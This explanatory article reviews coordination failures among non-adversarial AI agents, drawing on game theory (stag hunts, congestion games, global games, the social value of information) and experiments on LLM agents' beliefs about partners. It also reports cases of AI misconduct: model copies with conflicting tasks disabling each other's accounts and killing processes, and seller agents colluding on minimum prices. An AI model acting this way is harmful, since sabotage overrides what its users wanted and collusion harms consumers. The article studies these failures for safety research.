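# Harmful coordination failures among AI agents with no adversary present

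## What counts as a coordination failure without an adversary

A coordination failure occurs when the members of a group make choices that combine to produce a worse outcome for the group than another it could have reached. The idea comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and economists have long applied it to people, firms and states. It now matters for AI agents too, because organisations run many of them at once and those agents increasingly share software, money and services. Coordination failures can happen without an attack or a conspiracy, which are the main public worries about groups of AI agents.

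Suppose forty clinics send blood samples to one laboratory, and an AI agent at each clinic checks the laboratory's server for results once a minute. The server can answer 200 requests a minute, so it handles these easily. One morning it slows down. The agents have instructions to get results to the doctors promptly, so each starts checking every five seconds, which brings the total to 480 requests a minute. The server now spends most of its capacity turning requests away, the agents find no results and check even more often, and the doctors wait until the afternoon. No agent malfunctioned and nobody attacked the laboratory. If all forty agents had kept to one request a minute, the results would have arrived a little late, but an agent that slowed down alone would only have fallen behind the others.

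Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot thirty times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

### Agents, owners and adversaries

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then write, reason and follow instructions. An LLM agent is such a model set up to take actions over several steps towards a goal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe a loop: the model plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and plans again. The loop is what exposes agents to one another, since the result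 that one agent observes may be the effect of another agent's action. Each clinic's agent saw a delay and reacted to it, and the reaction became part of the delay that the other agents saw. (Words such as "plan" and "believe" describe patterns of output here. As Reid and colleagues put it, an agent plans when it produces what we would call planning in a person.)

"No adversary" means that nobody, inside or outside the system, is trying to cause the harm. The agents may still have different tasks and different owners. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. When agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise between them that no single organisation's controls cover, even if every owner is careful.

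*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) studied non-adversarial agents that each worked for a different simulated user but shared a resource, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse than a single agent serving every user. This comparison is important because a bad outcome alone does not prove a coordination failure, since the task may have been impossible. The single agent's better result shows that a better outcome was possible.

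### Four kinds of situation

In a coordination game, each agent does best by matching what the others do. Drivers are equally safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but not if half do each. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested this in a small driving simulation. They taught one model the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. These were GPT-3.5 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism does not depend on weak models, though, because each model had learned its rule correctly and the two rules clashed.

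Agents find it harder to match their choices when they prefer different outcomes. For example, two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a film and the other a concert. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of high-stakes test cases built on classic games, includes this game. Without communication, the models chose the same option in 47% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin.

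A stag hunt is a coordination game in which each agent chooses between a safe option and a joint option that brings a larger reward but fails unless enough agents choose it. Suppose two neighbours agree to carry a piano upstairs on Saturday. If both come, they can move it, but a neighbour who comes alone wastes the morning, so one who doubts the other will come stays at home. The models in *GT-HarmBench* varied widely in how often they chose the risky joint option, although both sides would have gained if both had chosen it.

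In congestion games, unlike matching games, a choice is good only if few others make it. The back road around a traffic jam saves time until too many drivers take it. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains why similar agents do badly in these games. Suppose 100 agents want to use a service with room for 60. If each independently decides at random, with a 60% chance of going, attendance stays fairly close to 60. If they all apply the same reasoning to the same attendance record and conclude that today will be quiet, all 100 turn up.

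The last type is the social dilemma, in which each agent gains by doing what harms the group. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies LLM agents that draw on a shared energy reserve, and attributes the failure to the cumulative effect of their withdrawals. Each withdrawal meets an agent's present demand, and no single one empties the reserve. Hammond and colleagues report a similar pattern from GovSim, a test in which groups of LLM agents manage a fishery, a pasture or a pollution limit. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases.

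The stag hunt and the social dilemma can look alike from outside, since both may end with everyone worse off and no agent able to gain by changing its own choice alone. Game theorists call a situation where no agent can gain that way an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the piano-movers also have a better equilibrium, which they could reach if they had enough confidence in each other. The flatmates, in the social dilemma, have no better equilibrium, because even a flatmate who is certain that the others will wash up still saves ten minutes by not doing so. Real cases are often mixed, as with the clinics' agents, who face some congestion and some social dilemma.

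### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The most widely used classification in the field comes from the same Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond and colleagues. It sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and by whether the agents' objectives are identical, overlapping or opposed. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a running catalogue of AI risks, has since adopted this classification.

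Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal, by which Hammond and colleagues mean strictly identical goals. Two runners who both want the gold medal have only symmetric goals, since just one of them can win it. Two members of a relay team have identical goals if they care only about the team's result. People rarely share a goal so completely, but a company can easily give ten AI agents exactly the same one, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to arise mostly in this way.

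Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" in an unusually broad sense, to cover any outcome among agents with partly overlapping interests where another available outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. This includes wars and lawsuits, but also social dilemmas such as the overfishing of a lake, even when nobody is hostile. The stag hunt is harder to classify. The neighbours' interests are not quite identical, since the one who stays at home loses nothing when the other turns up alone, but neither gains from the failure. Hammond and colleagues allow for this by extending miscoordination to situations with a large element of common interest.

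Harm without an adversary includes all miscoordination, as well as conflict that arises by accident between agents whose owners meant no harm. In an experiment by Anthropic, researchers told three copies of one model to move the same piece of server software to a new programming language, but named a different language to each copy and did not mention the others. The copies soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. This is a borderline case because the agents ended up attacking one another, but it counts because no user wanted a fight and the inference that started the sabotage was false. The researchers planted the contradiction between the tasks, but they modelled it on behaviour they had seen in real deployments.

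*Institutional AI* (2026) argues that technical repairs such as communication standards and shared conventions can fix miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion are hard to fix this way because they follow from agents pursuing what benefits them. That seems right for the flatmates but fits the three copies less well. The copies' instructions were incompatible, but many runs ended in a truce once the agents recognised that the others had different orders, not hostile intentions, and in those runs they asked a human to step in.

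Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents become better at communicating and at predicting each other, though conflict and collusion could get worse. They reason that agents with one shared goal have no reason to lie to each other, so one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. On this view, trouble remains mainly where there is no time to communicate or where communicating takes too many resources. Some later evidence supports them. In the programming-language experiment, 98% of runs with the recent Claude model Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. However, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) found that more capable models sometimes helped their partners less, even when they lost nothing by helping and the instructions asked for it. Greater capability therefore removes some failures but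 can't be relied on to remove them in general.

In collusion, by contrast, the agents coordinate well but harm others. Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game as competing sellers, each told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by using a public board of listings. Private channels and accurate mutual prediction would prevent much miscoordination, but they would also help a cartel. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), points out that the year's prominent incidents included agents coordinating when their developers had meant them to work independently, and warns against treating collusion as the only failure worth preparing for.

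### Faults in one agent and failures between agents

Not every disaster in a group of agents is a coordination failure. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives two hypothetical cases that show the difference.

In a manufacturing company, a forecasting agent misreads a chart and takes 10,500 units for 105,000. This is a malfunction, and it would be one even if no other agent existed. It becomes a cascade, an error that passes down a chain and costs more at each step, when a purchasing agent orders material for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The other agents increase the harm, but correcting the first reading would have prevented all of it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) likewise lists cascades separately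 from coordination failures, in which agents work at cross-purposes.

In the second case, no agent misreads anything. A retailer's forecasting agent correctly spots a craze for old games consoles and predicts a 300% surge in demand. The stock agent places a huge order, which makes sense at current prices. The pricing agent raises prices by 250%, which makes sense if supply is short. Either decision alone might have made money, but together they mean that demand collapses because of the higher prices just as the consoles arrive.

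A rough test is to judge each agent by its own task and the information it had. If one of them got something wrong, the fault lies in that agent, and any spread of the error to other agents is a cascade. If every agent passes and the result is still bad, the failure lies in how their actions combined. Some cases remain unclear under this test. Reid and colleagues classify the consoles case as "deficient theory of mind", meaning a failure to model what other agents know and will do, and one could fairly call that a defect in the stock agent and the pricing agent. It is an unusual defect, however, because it can do no damage until a second agent is present, and tests of one agent at a time will miss it.

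### Suspected causes and kinds of evidence

Researchers suspect four causes in LLM agents:

- Wrong beliefs: an agent's estimate of what the others know, want or will do is systematically off, so it prepares for partners it does not have.
- Overthinking: added reasoning leads an agent away from the obvious joint choice and makes the group's result worse.
- Framing: the wording or story around a choice changes what agents do, although the consequences stay the same.
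- Disclosure: showing agents more about one another's actions, values or situation can pull their choices apart, or push them all into the same bad one.

Correlated behaviour makes all four worse, because agents that share a model, data, a prompt or a rule tend to make the same mistake at the same moment. The list is also not exhaustive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can correctly predict a partner's move but then fail to act on the prediction, a problem that better beliefs would not fix.

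Several kinds of evidence bear on these causes. Theory can prove what follows if agents have certain beliefs and aims, but not whether LLM agents have them. Controlled games are the best tool for isolating a cause, because a researcher can change one thing, such as the wording, and keep the rest fixed. However, their results may not carry over to real use. Reid and colleagues ask whether greed in a stylised two-player dilemma predicts greed in an actual negotiation over resources, and often nobody knows. Trials on shared work are closer to real use, but so much varies at once that the cause of a failure is harder to identify. Official reconstructions of flash events, the very fast price crashes in markets where algorithms trade, document large real losses, though the algorithms were far simpler than LLM agents. Simulated markets with LLM agents can show whether small errors add up to large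 price swings, but only under the trading rules the designers chose.

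## What theory predicts when well-meaning agents must guess each other's choices

Game theorists worked out much of what can go wrong among well-meaning agents decades before anyone built an LLM agent. Their results describe what agents with given beliefs and aims will do, so they apply to software as readily as to people, provided its beliefs and aims match the ones assumed. The arithmetic is mostly simple, and it shows how small an error can be and still spoil the result for everybody.

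### How sure an agent must be of the others

In one version of the stag hunt, an agent that chooses stag, the risky joint option, gets 4 if everyone else also chooses stag and 0 otherwise. An agent that chooses hare, the safe option, gets 3 whatever the others do. With two players, an agent that assigns probability q to its partner choosing stag expects an average of 4q from stag, which is more than 3 only if q is above 0.75. An agent that thinks its partner is 70% likely to choose stag is therefore right, given that belief, to choose hare.

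With ten players, all nine others have to join. If the agent treats their choices as independent, the chance of that is q⁹, so stag is worth 4q⁹. Setting this equal to 3 gives q = 0.75^(1/9), so the agent must now be about 97% sure that each of the others will join, even though the payoffs are the same as before. With a hundred players, it must be about 99.7% sure.

Suppose that all ten agents are willing to join and that each would fail to turn up only one time in a hundred, through some breakdown of its own. An agent that knew this would put the chance of all nine others turning up at 0.99⁹, or 91%, expect 3.65 from stag, and join. But if every agent believes that the others are only 95% reliable, each puts the chance at 63%, expects 2.52 from stag, and chooses hare. They all miss the better outcome because of an error of four percentage points. With two players the same error would do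 no damage, since 0.95 and 0.99 are both well above the 0.75 threshold. The agents can't correct the error through experience, because nobody chooses stag and so they never find out how reliable the others would have been. An agent that learns from past choices will become even more pessimistic.

Agents need near-certainty partly because everyone must join. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) generalize the calculation to projects that succeed if at least M of N agents take part. If nine of the ten are enough, the confidence each agent needs in each of the others falls from 0.97 to about 0.89, so agents who think the others 95% reliable will join. Relaxing the requirement slightly can therefore fix a failure that looked like a lack of trust. The 0.97 figure also depends on the agents choosing independently. If the nine others are copies of one model and always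 choose alike, the chance that they all join is q, and 0.75 is enough again.

### Why a group may settle on the worse equilibrium

Everyone choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing hare. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two ways of comparing such equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player does better in it than in the other, so stag is payoff-dominant here. In a symmetric two-player game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the better bet for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. At those odds, stag is worth 2 on average and hare is worth 3, so hare is risk-dominant. The two standards conflict whenever the payoff-dominant action is the better bet only for a player who is more than 50% confident that the other will choose it too.

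In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how people can coordinate on a focal point, an option that stands out even if its payoff is no better than the others'. He asked people where and when they would try to meet somebody in New York if the two could not communicate. Many picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Noon is no better for a meeting than ten past four, but each person expects the other to find it obvious. Focal points work only if the agents find the same things obvious, which is plausible for agents trained on much the same text and less plausible for agents from different developers with different instructions.

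Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that, even without a focal point, a little uncertainty about the payoffs is often enough to single out one equilibrium. Games with this uncertainty are called global games, and Morris and Shin (2000) work through the original example in *Global Games*. Two players decide whether to invest in a project of quality θ. A player who invests gets θ if the other invests too and θ − 1 if not, and a player who stays out gets 0. If θ is above 1, investing is best whatever the other does, and if θ is below 0, staying out is best. In between, it is an equilibrium for both to invest and also for both to stay out. The two-player stag hunt above is the case θ = 0.25 in different units, since hunting stag rather than hare gains a player a quarter of the top prize if the other joins and loses three quarters of it if not.

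Suppose each player sees θ only through a private reading with a small random error. If a player's reading is barely above 0, the other's reading is about equally likely to be lower or higher. If it is lower, it is probably below 0, where staying out is best in any case. The player therefore expects that it would be investing alone about half the time and would lose on average, so it stays out. A player with a slightly higher reading can foresee this and also stays out, and so on upwards. The same argument runs downwards from 1, where players invest. The two arguments meet at ½, because a player with exactly that reading thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out, and expects ½ − ½ = 0 from investing. The only remaining rule is to invest above ½ and stay out below it, however small the errors are.

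Both players gain from investing together whenever θ is above 0, but this model predicts that they will miss that gain when θ is between 0 and ½. The stag hunt above, at 0.25, falls in that range. In the version without errors, this loss was possible but not predicted.

Morris and Shin find the same cutoff for any number of players, as long as the return rises steadily with the share who invest. They also give a shortcut that avoids a long chain of reasoning. Each agent assumes that the share of others who invest is equally likely to be anything from none to all, and chooses the best action on that assumption. In the ten-player stag hunt, this means each number of other joiners, from zero to nine, has a one-in-ten chance. The expected payoff from stag is then 0.4, so agents would choose it over a certain 3 only if its payoff rose from 4 to more than 30.

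The prediction depends on the errors being private. If all the agents read the same exact figure from the same source, both equilibria are possible again and a focal point may decide between them. Economists also use the cutoff as a benchmark. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies it to simulated AI investors who must decide whether to leave a fund.

Morris and Shin also consider whether the players could coordinate by talking. If a player who stays out is indifferent to what the other does, honest announcements can bring about the best outcome. But if each player gets some small benefit whenever the other invests, even while staying out itself, each has a reason to encourage the other regardless of its own plans, and the announcements are no longer fully believable. Some talk may still help, but it can't secure the best outcome. Hammond and colleagues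 hope that better communication will ease miscoordination. By this reasoning, it should for agents with strictly identical goals, but a slight side benefit, such as one company's agent gaining from work that another company's agent does, can be enough to undermine it.

### Similar agents and limited capacity

Agents that all choose alike coordinate more easily in a stag hunt, but in a congestion game they crowd into the same place. Suppose each of N agents requests a service with probability p. Similarity among the agents changes how far demand strays from its average, but not the average itself, which is Np.

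A single agent's request has a variance of p(1 − p), variance being the average squared distance from the mean. If the agents choose independently, their variances add up to Np(1 − p). If any two agents' choices have a correlation of r, every pair contributes as well. Counting each pair in both directions, there are N(N − 1) such contributions of rp(1 − p). The total, which *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* derives in an appendix, is:

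Variance of demand = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Suppose 100 agents each have a 50% chance of requesting a service that can handle 60 requests. With r = 0, the variance is 25, so the standard deviation is 5. Capacity is two standard deviations above the average of 50, and under the bell-curve approximation demand exceeds it about 2% of the time. With r = 0.1, the bracket equals 10.9 and the standard deviation rises to 16.5. Capacity is then only 0.6 standard deviations above the average, and the probability of overload is about 27%. Few people watching two of these agents would notice a correlation of 0.1, but across the group it makes demand vary about as much as if nine independent agents were each making eleven requests at a time.

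The 27% figure depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose the agents choose independently in nine rounds out of ten, and in the tenth they all follow the same coin toss. The correlation is again 0.1, but overloads occur in only about 7% of rounds. In most of those overloads, all 100 agents request the 60 places. An operator who measures only the average correlation between agents therefore can't tell whether to prepare for frequent moderate overloads or rare extreme ones.

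When average demand equals capacity, correlation probably makes overloads larger rather than more likely, although *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* concludes from the formula that they become more likely. With 100 agents, p = 0.6 and a capacity of 60, demand exceeds capacity nearly half the time with or without correlation, because the average is already at the limit. But average excess demand rises from about 2 requests per round to 6.5 when r rises from 0 to 0.1. Correlation makes overload much more likely only when there is spare capacity, which is also when an operator would feel safe.

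The El Farol problem concerns the source of the correlation, which the formula takes as given. The economist Brian Arthur named the problem after a bar in Santa Fe. In Arthur (1994), *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, 100 people decide each week whether to go to the bar, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They can't consult one another and know only the attendance in past weeks. No forecast can be right if everyone shares it. If they all expect a quiet night, they all go, and if they all expect a crowd, nobody does.

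Arthur simulated this with simple forecasting rules. Given the same past figures, one rule repeated last week's attendance and predicted 35, another averaged the last four weeks and predicted 49, and a third repeated the figure from five weeks ago and predicted 76. Each simulated person held a random handful of such rules and acted on whichever had lately been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60, although nobody aimed for that and individual weeks went well above and below it. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and the rest predicted fewer, but people kept switching between rules. If too many rules predicted a crowd, the bar stayed quiet, those rules became less accurate, and people switched to others.

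This correction relies on people holding different rules. Arthur leaves the reader to work out what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. They would all rank the rules identically and follow the same one, so attendance would be 100 or 0 every week. Better forecasting rules wouldn't help if all the agents adopted them. Experiments with language-model agents have since tested this.

### When more information hurts a group

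David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that a lone decision-maker can't lose by having more information. He called one source of information more informative than another if the second amounts to the first with noise added. Anyone with the more informative source could add the noise themselves and act as they would have with the other, so the more informative source is at least as good for every decision. The proof assumes that the agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) notes that some other ways of updating can leave an agent worse off with information than without it, although an agent that only underreacts to evidence still does no worse with some evidence than with none. Nobody has shown that LLM agents follow Bayes' rule in general. If a group of them does worse after being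 told more, the cause may therefore be how each agent updates its beliefs and not how their choices interact.

Groups can lose even if every member reasons perfectly. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that one way this can happen is when news stops people from insuring each other. Imagine two farmers, one whose field does well only in wet years and one whose field does well only in dry years. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and a good harvest is 100 sacks while a bad one is nothing. If the farmers agree before the season to share their harvests, each is sure of 50 sacks. But if a perfect weather forecast appears before they sign, the farmer who is about to have a good year no longer wants to share. Seen from before the forecast, each farmer then faces an even chance of 100 sacks or none instead of a certain 50, so the forecast makes both worse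 off even though it is accurate.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, found a different route, which bears more directly on coordination. Each member of a large group wants its action to be close to some unknown quantity, such as next month's demand, and also close to what the others do. Each has a private estimate of the quantity, and everyone sees one public estimate as well. Let α be the precision of the public estimate and β that of a private one, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight that members put on matching one another. (Morris and Shin write r for this weight.) The share of attention that each member gives to the public estimate is then:

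α / [α + (1 − w)β]

If w is zero, this is the share that the estimate's accuracy justifies. As w rises, members rely more on the public estimate because it is also their best clue to what the others will do. Suppose w is 0.75 and private estimates are eight times as precise as the public one. Accuracy alone would justify a weight of one ninth on the public estimate, but members give it one third. Their average squared error is then a third larger than if the public estimate had never been published. No member has made a mistake, since any member that ignored the public estimate would drift away from the rest. The damage is even greater if what matters is the group's average action, because private errors tend to cancel out across the group but the shared public error does not.

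In this model, greater public precision does harm if w is above 0.5 and β is larger than α / [(2w − 1)(1 − w)]. Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model actually favours transparency, and there is a good deal of support for this in the algebra. The harmful range is widest at w = 0.75, where it covers only public estimates less than one eighth as precise as private ones. Few central banks can be that badly informed compared with ordinary traders. But even well outside that range, publishing an estimate can leave the group worse off than publishing nothing. With w = 0.75, publishing is better only if the public estimate is at least half as precise as the private ones. A crude dashboard shared by agents that each have detailed data of their own could plausibly be less precise than that.

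The result also depends on how welfare is measured. Morris and Shin treat matching the others as a contest in which one member's gain is another's loss, so agreement has no value to the group. In a stag hunt, agreement is very valuable to the group, and a shared signal that gets everyone to join may be worth having even if it is inaccurate. In congestion games, by contrast, members want to differ from one another, and Morris and Shin show that they give too much weight to their private estimates and too little to the public one.

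### Guessing how far the others have reasoned

Every calculation so far depends on a belief about what the others will do, which an agent could try to form by reasoning about how they reason. Economists often model this with level-k reasoning. A level-0 player chooses without considering the other players, perhaps at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. The standard example is a game where everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player says 33 and a level-2 player says 22. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, which usually loses because most people in experiments stop after a step or two. A player does best by reasoning one step further than the others, which requires knowing how far they went.

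In the two-player stag hunt, players' choices depend on what they assume about level 0, and further levels of reasoning don't change the result. If level 0 chooses by coin toss, a level-1 player chooses hare, a level-2 player expects hare and chooses it too, and every higher level does the same. If level 0 chose stag by habit, every higher level would choose stag.

In the El Farol bar problem, level-0 players choose at random and would produce a crowd of about 50, so a level-1 player goes. A level-2 player expects everyone to go and stays home, and a level-3 player expects an empty bar and goes. If all 100 people reason to the same depth, the bar is either packed or empty, and if they all reason one step further, they switch from one failure to the other. A population with mixed depths would do better, for much the same reason that Arthur's mixed forecasting rules did.

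A designer can choose rules that don't require agents to reason deeply about one another. In *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, Börgers and Li (2018) call a set of rules strategically simple if an agent can find its best choice using only its beliefs about what the others want and certainty that they are rational, so that its choice doesn't depend on what the others believe about it or about its beliefs.

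The main example is a sale between one seller and one buyer. Under a price cap, the seller may ask any price up to the cap, and the buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer only has to compare the price with what the item is worth to him, and the seller only has to estimate what the buyer would pay. If the item is worth 40 to her and she thinks the buyer is equally likely to value it at 60 or 90, asking 60 earns her a certain 20, while asking 90 earns her 50 half the time, or 25 on average. She asks 90 if the cap allows, without having to consider what the buyer believes about her. In a double auction, by contrast, both sides name a price at the same time. The seller would like to ask just under the buyer's bid, but his bid depends on what he expects her to ask, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and this chain may never end.

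The stag hunt isn't strategically simple. Even if each player knows that the other is rational and prefers 4 to 3, both stag and hare are reasonable choices. The game becomes strategically simple if one player moves first, visibly and irreversibly. If the first chooses stag, the second will too because 4 beats 3, and the first needs to know only that the second is rational and has those preferences. Moving in turn helps less when there are more players. If ten agents choose in turn, the first has to trust the second to trust the third, so beliefs about other agents' beliefs matter again. At the crowded bar, issuing only 59 tickets would keep attendance below 60, and anyone who wanted to go could ask for one without guessing who else would.

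Strategic simplicity may not be enough for LLM agents, however. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested four models in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever anyone else does, so these auctions already satisfy Börgers and Li's definition. All four models bid too low on average. Zhu and colleagues then tried a format where the price rises step by step and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. For the weakest bidder, Google's Gemma 3, the average shortfall dropped from $5.30 to $0.30 on items worth up to $49. Prompts to think about opponents' actions or beliefs made play worse overall. The experiment deliberately used older models because newer ones already bid close to the right amount, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about current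 systems.

Where designers can't simplify the rules, the predictions depend on inputs that the mathematics doesn't supply. The stag hunt needs a figure for how reliable each agent thinks the others are, the congestion formula needs a correlation, and level-k reasoning needs a starting guess. These inputs can differ even among agents with identical instructions. Anand and colleagues found that AI investors with the same prompt could form different beliefs about one another. LLM agents learned what they know about partners largely from text about people, and theory alone can't tell us whether that leads them to expect 99% reliability from nine other agents, 95%, or something close to 50%.

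## Experiments on what agents believe about each other

An agent that chooses hare in a stag hunt may doubt its partner, or it may expect the partner to choose stag and still pick the wrong option. The choice looks the same either way, so researchers have started to measure agents' beliefs as well as their actions. They can ask a model what it expects, interrupt its written reasoning to ask, or try to read the expectation from the model's internal activity. This lets them tell whether an agent formed a wrong belief, failed to revise it, or held a correct belief but didn't act on it.

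### Forming a belief about a partner

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three models whose internal activity could be inspected: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played a simplified form of poker, repeated games in which two players each pick A or B, and The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know the secret word and the others try to identify that player.

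As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Sobotka and colleagues recorded these numbers just before the model gave its move, then fitted a linear probe (a weighted sum of the numbers) to predict something the model could not see, such as how often its opponent tends to play A. They also asked the model directly about the same thing.

On new games, the probe was more accurate than the model's own answers in four out of five comparisons. A similar formula fitted directly to the moves and payoffs in the prompt did little better than chance at identifying the opponent's type, which suggests that the probe was reading an answer the model had already partly computed. But the models had difficulty combining inferences. When the prompt gave two possible strategies for the opponent, the probe identified the right one more than 75% of the time for the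 larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. When each possible opponent used one strategy in red rounds and another in blue rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

Coordination often also requires an agent to work out what its partner knows. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sally-Anne* with "epistemic Schelling points", focal points that depend on what the players know about each other. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". If both know each other's profession, the natural choice is "stitches", which fits both. If the tailor knows the surgeon's profession but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of cloth.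 If neither knows the other's profession, "bicycle" is the best choice because it fits neither.

Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in nearly every game where at least one player knew the other's profession. When only one player knew, most other models did so in 20–30% of games, compared with 6% for random choice. The informed player typically chose its own word or the shared one, as if its partner could also know its profession. When neither player knew, most models almost never succeeded unless the prompt told them to think about the other's knowledge, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction.

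These rates are rough because each model played only ten games for each combination of knowledge and prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so it may have found the intended words more obvious than other models did. Still, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports a similar weakness in frontier agents playing very simple games with unfamiliar partners, and attributes it partly to poor reasoning about what the partner will do.

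### When a true statement or an empty label changes the belief

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) reports a four-player stag hunt played by Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Choosing stag earned an agent 10 points if all four chose it and nothing otherwise, while choosing hare always earned 3. Before each round, every agent sent the group a one-word message. No agent was instructed to deceive the others in the games described here, though the paper also covers games with deceivers.

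In some four-agent games, each agent saw messages only from its two neighbours. When the prompt didn't mention this restriction, all four agents chose stag in every round of 20 five-round games. When the prompt did mention it, all four chose stag in only 5% of rounds. In another arrangement, three of the agents saw only the central agent's messages, and mentioning this cut the share of rounds in which all four chose stag from 80% to zero.

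Stag was worth choosing if the chance of everyone else joining was above 30%. An agent that believed its two neighbours' messages therefore needed only 30% confidence that the player it couldn't hear would join too. The agents that knew about the missing messages earned 2.4 points a round on average, less than the 3 they would have earned if everyone had chosen hare.

El Mir and colleagues suggest that the announcement made agents wonder about the unseen player's intentions. That is plausible, but they didn't measure beliefs directly, and the prompts differed in other ways. The prompt that announced the restriction also told agents to consider what unseen players might have said and asked whether it was safe to cooperate. The silent prompt left out the number of players and hid the unseen player's past moves. Even when every agent could see every message, the group succeeded in 70% of rounds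 with the first kind of prompt and 100% with the silent kind, so missing messages can't explain that difference. The experiment shows that limited communication doesn't have to prevent coordination, but it doesn't show which words in the prompt lowered the success rate.

Agents may also trust a description of their partner too readily. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in five games and gave each model a score for how similar its partner was to it. Their main game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or, selfishly, defect. They sampled each decision ten times. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, still defected at a score of 0% but always cooperated at 100%. These models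 reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.

Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. If a model thinks there is a probability s that its partner will make the same choice it does, and that the partner will otherwise defect, it expects 2s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if s is above one half. Some of the models reasoned roughly like this. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound, because neither player's choice causes the other's. GPT-5.4 mini treated its partner as a separate decision-maker and defected even at a score of 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80% and never at the highest scores.

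The source of the score made little difference to whether the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told in the prompt that the score compared random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but when the random score reached 100%, DeepSeek cooperated in about 25% of cases and Gemma in about 67%.

Models also overestimated their similarity to each other when they judged it themselves. Kundu and colleagues showed them each other's answers and explanations from a very difficult exam on which their answers often disagreed, and they still rated each other as highly similar. The models almost always defected when given scores based on their actual agreement on that exam, but obtained about 62% of the possible gain from cooperation when they used their own ratings. The error helped in this case, but a model that cooperates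 because of a meaningless score will also cooperate with a partner that defects.

In the stag hunt, similarity scores affected choices mainly when the scores were low. They also increased cooperation much less in a social dilemma with more than two players.

### Failing to revise a belief

An agent should give more weight to a partner's actual behaviour than to a label, and Bayes' rule gives exactly how much each action should change the agent's belief. In one of Sobotka and colleagues' games, the opponent is one of two types. One type plays A 28% of the time and the other 63%. Each time the opponent plays A, whether in round 1 or round 15, the agent should multiply its odds that the opponent is the 63% type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25. An agent that starts with a 50% belief that it faces that type should therefore move to 69% after one A and 84% after two.

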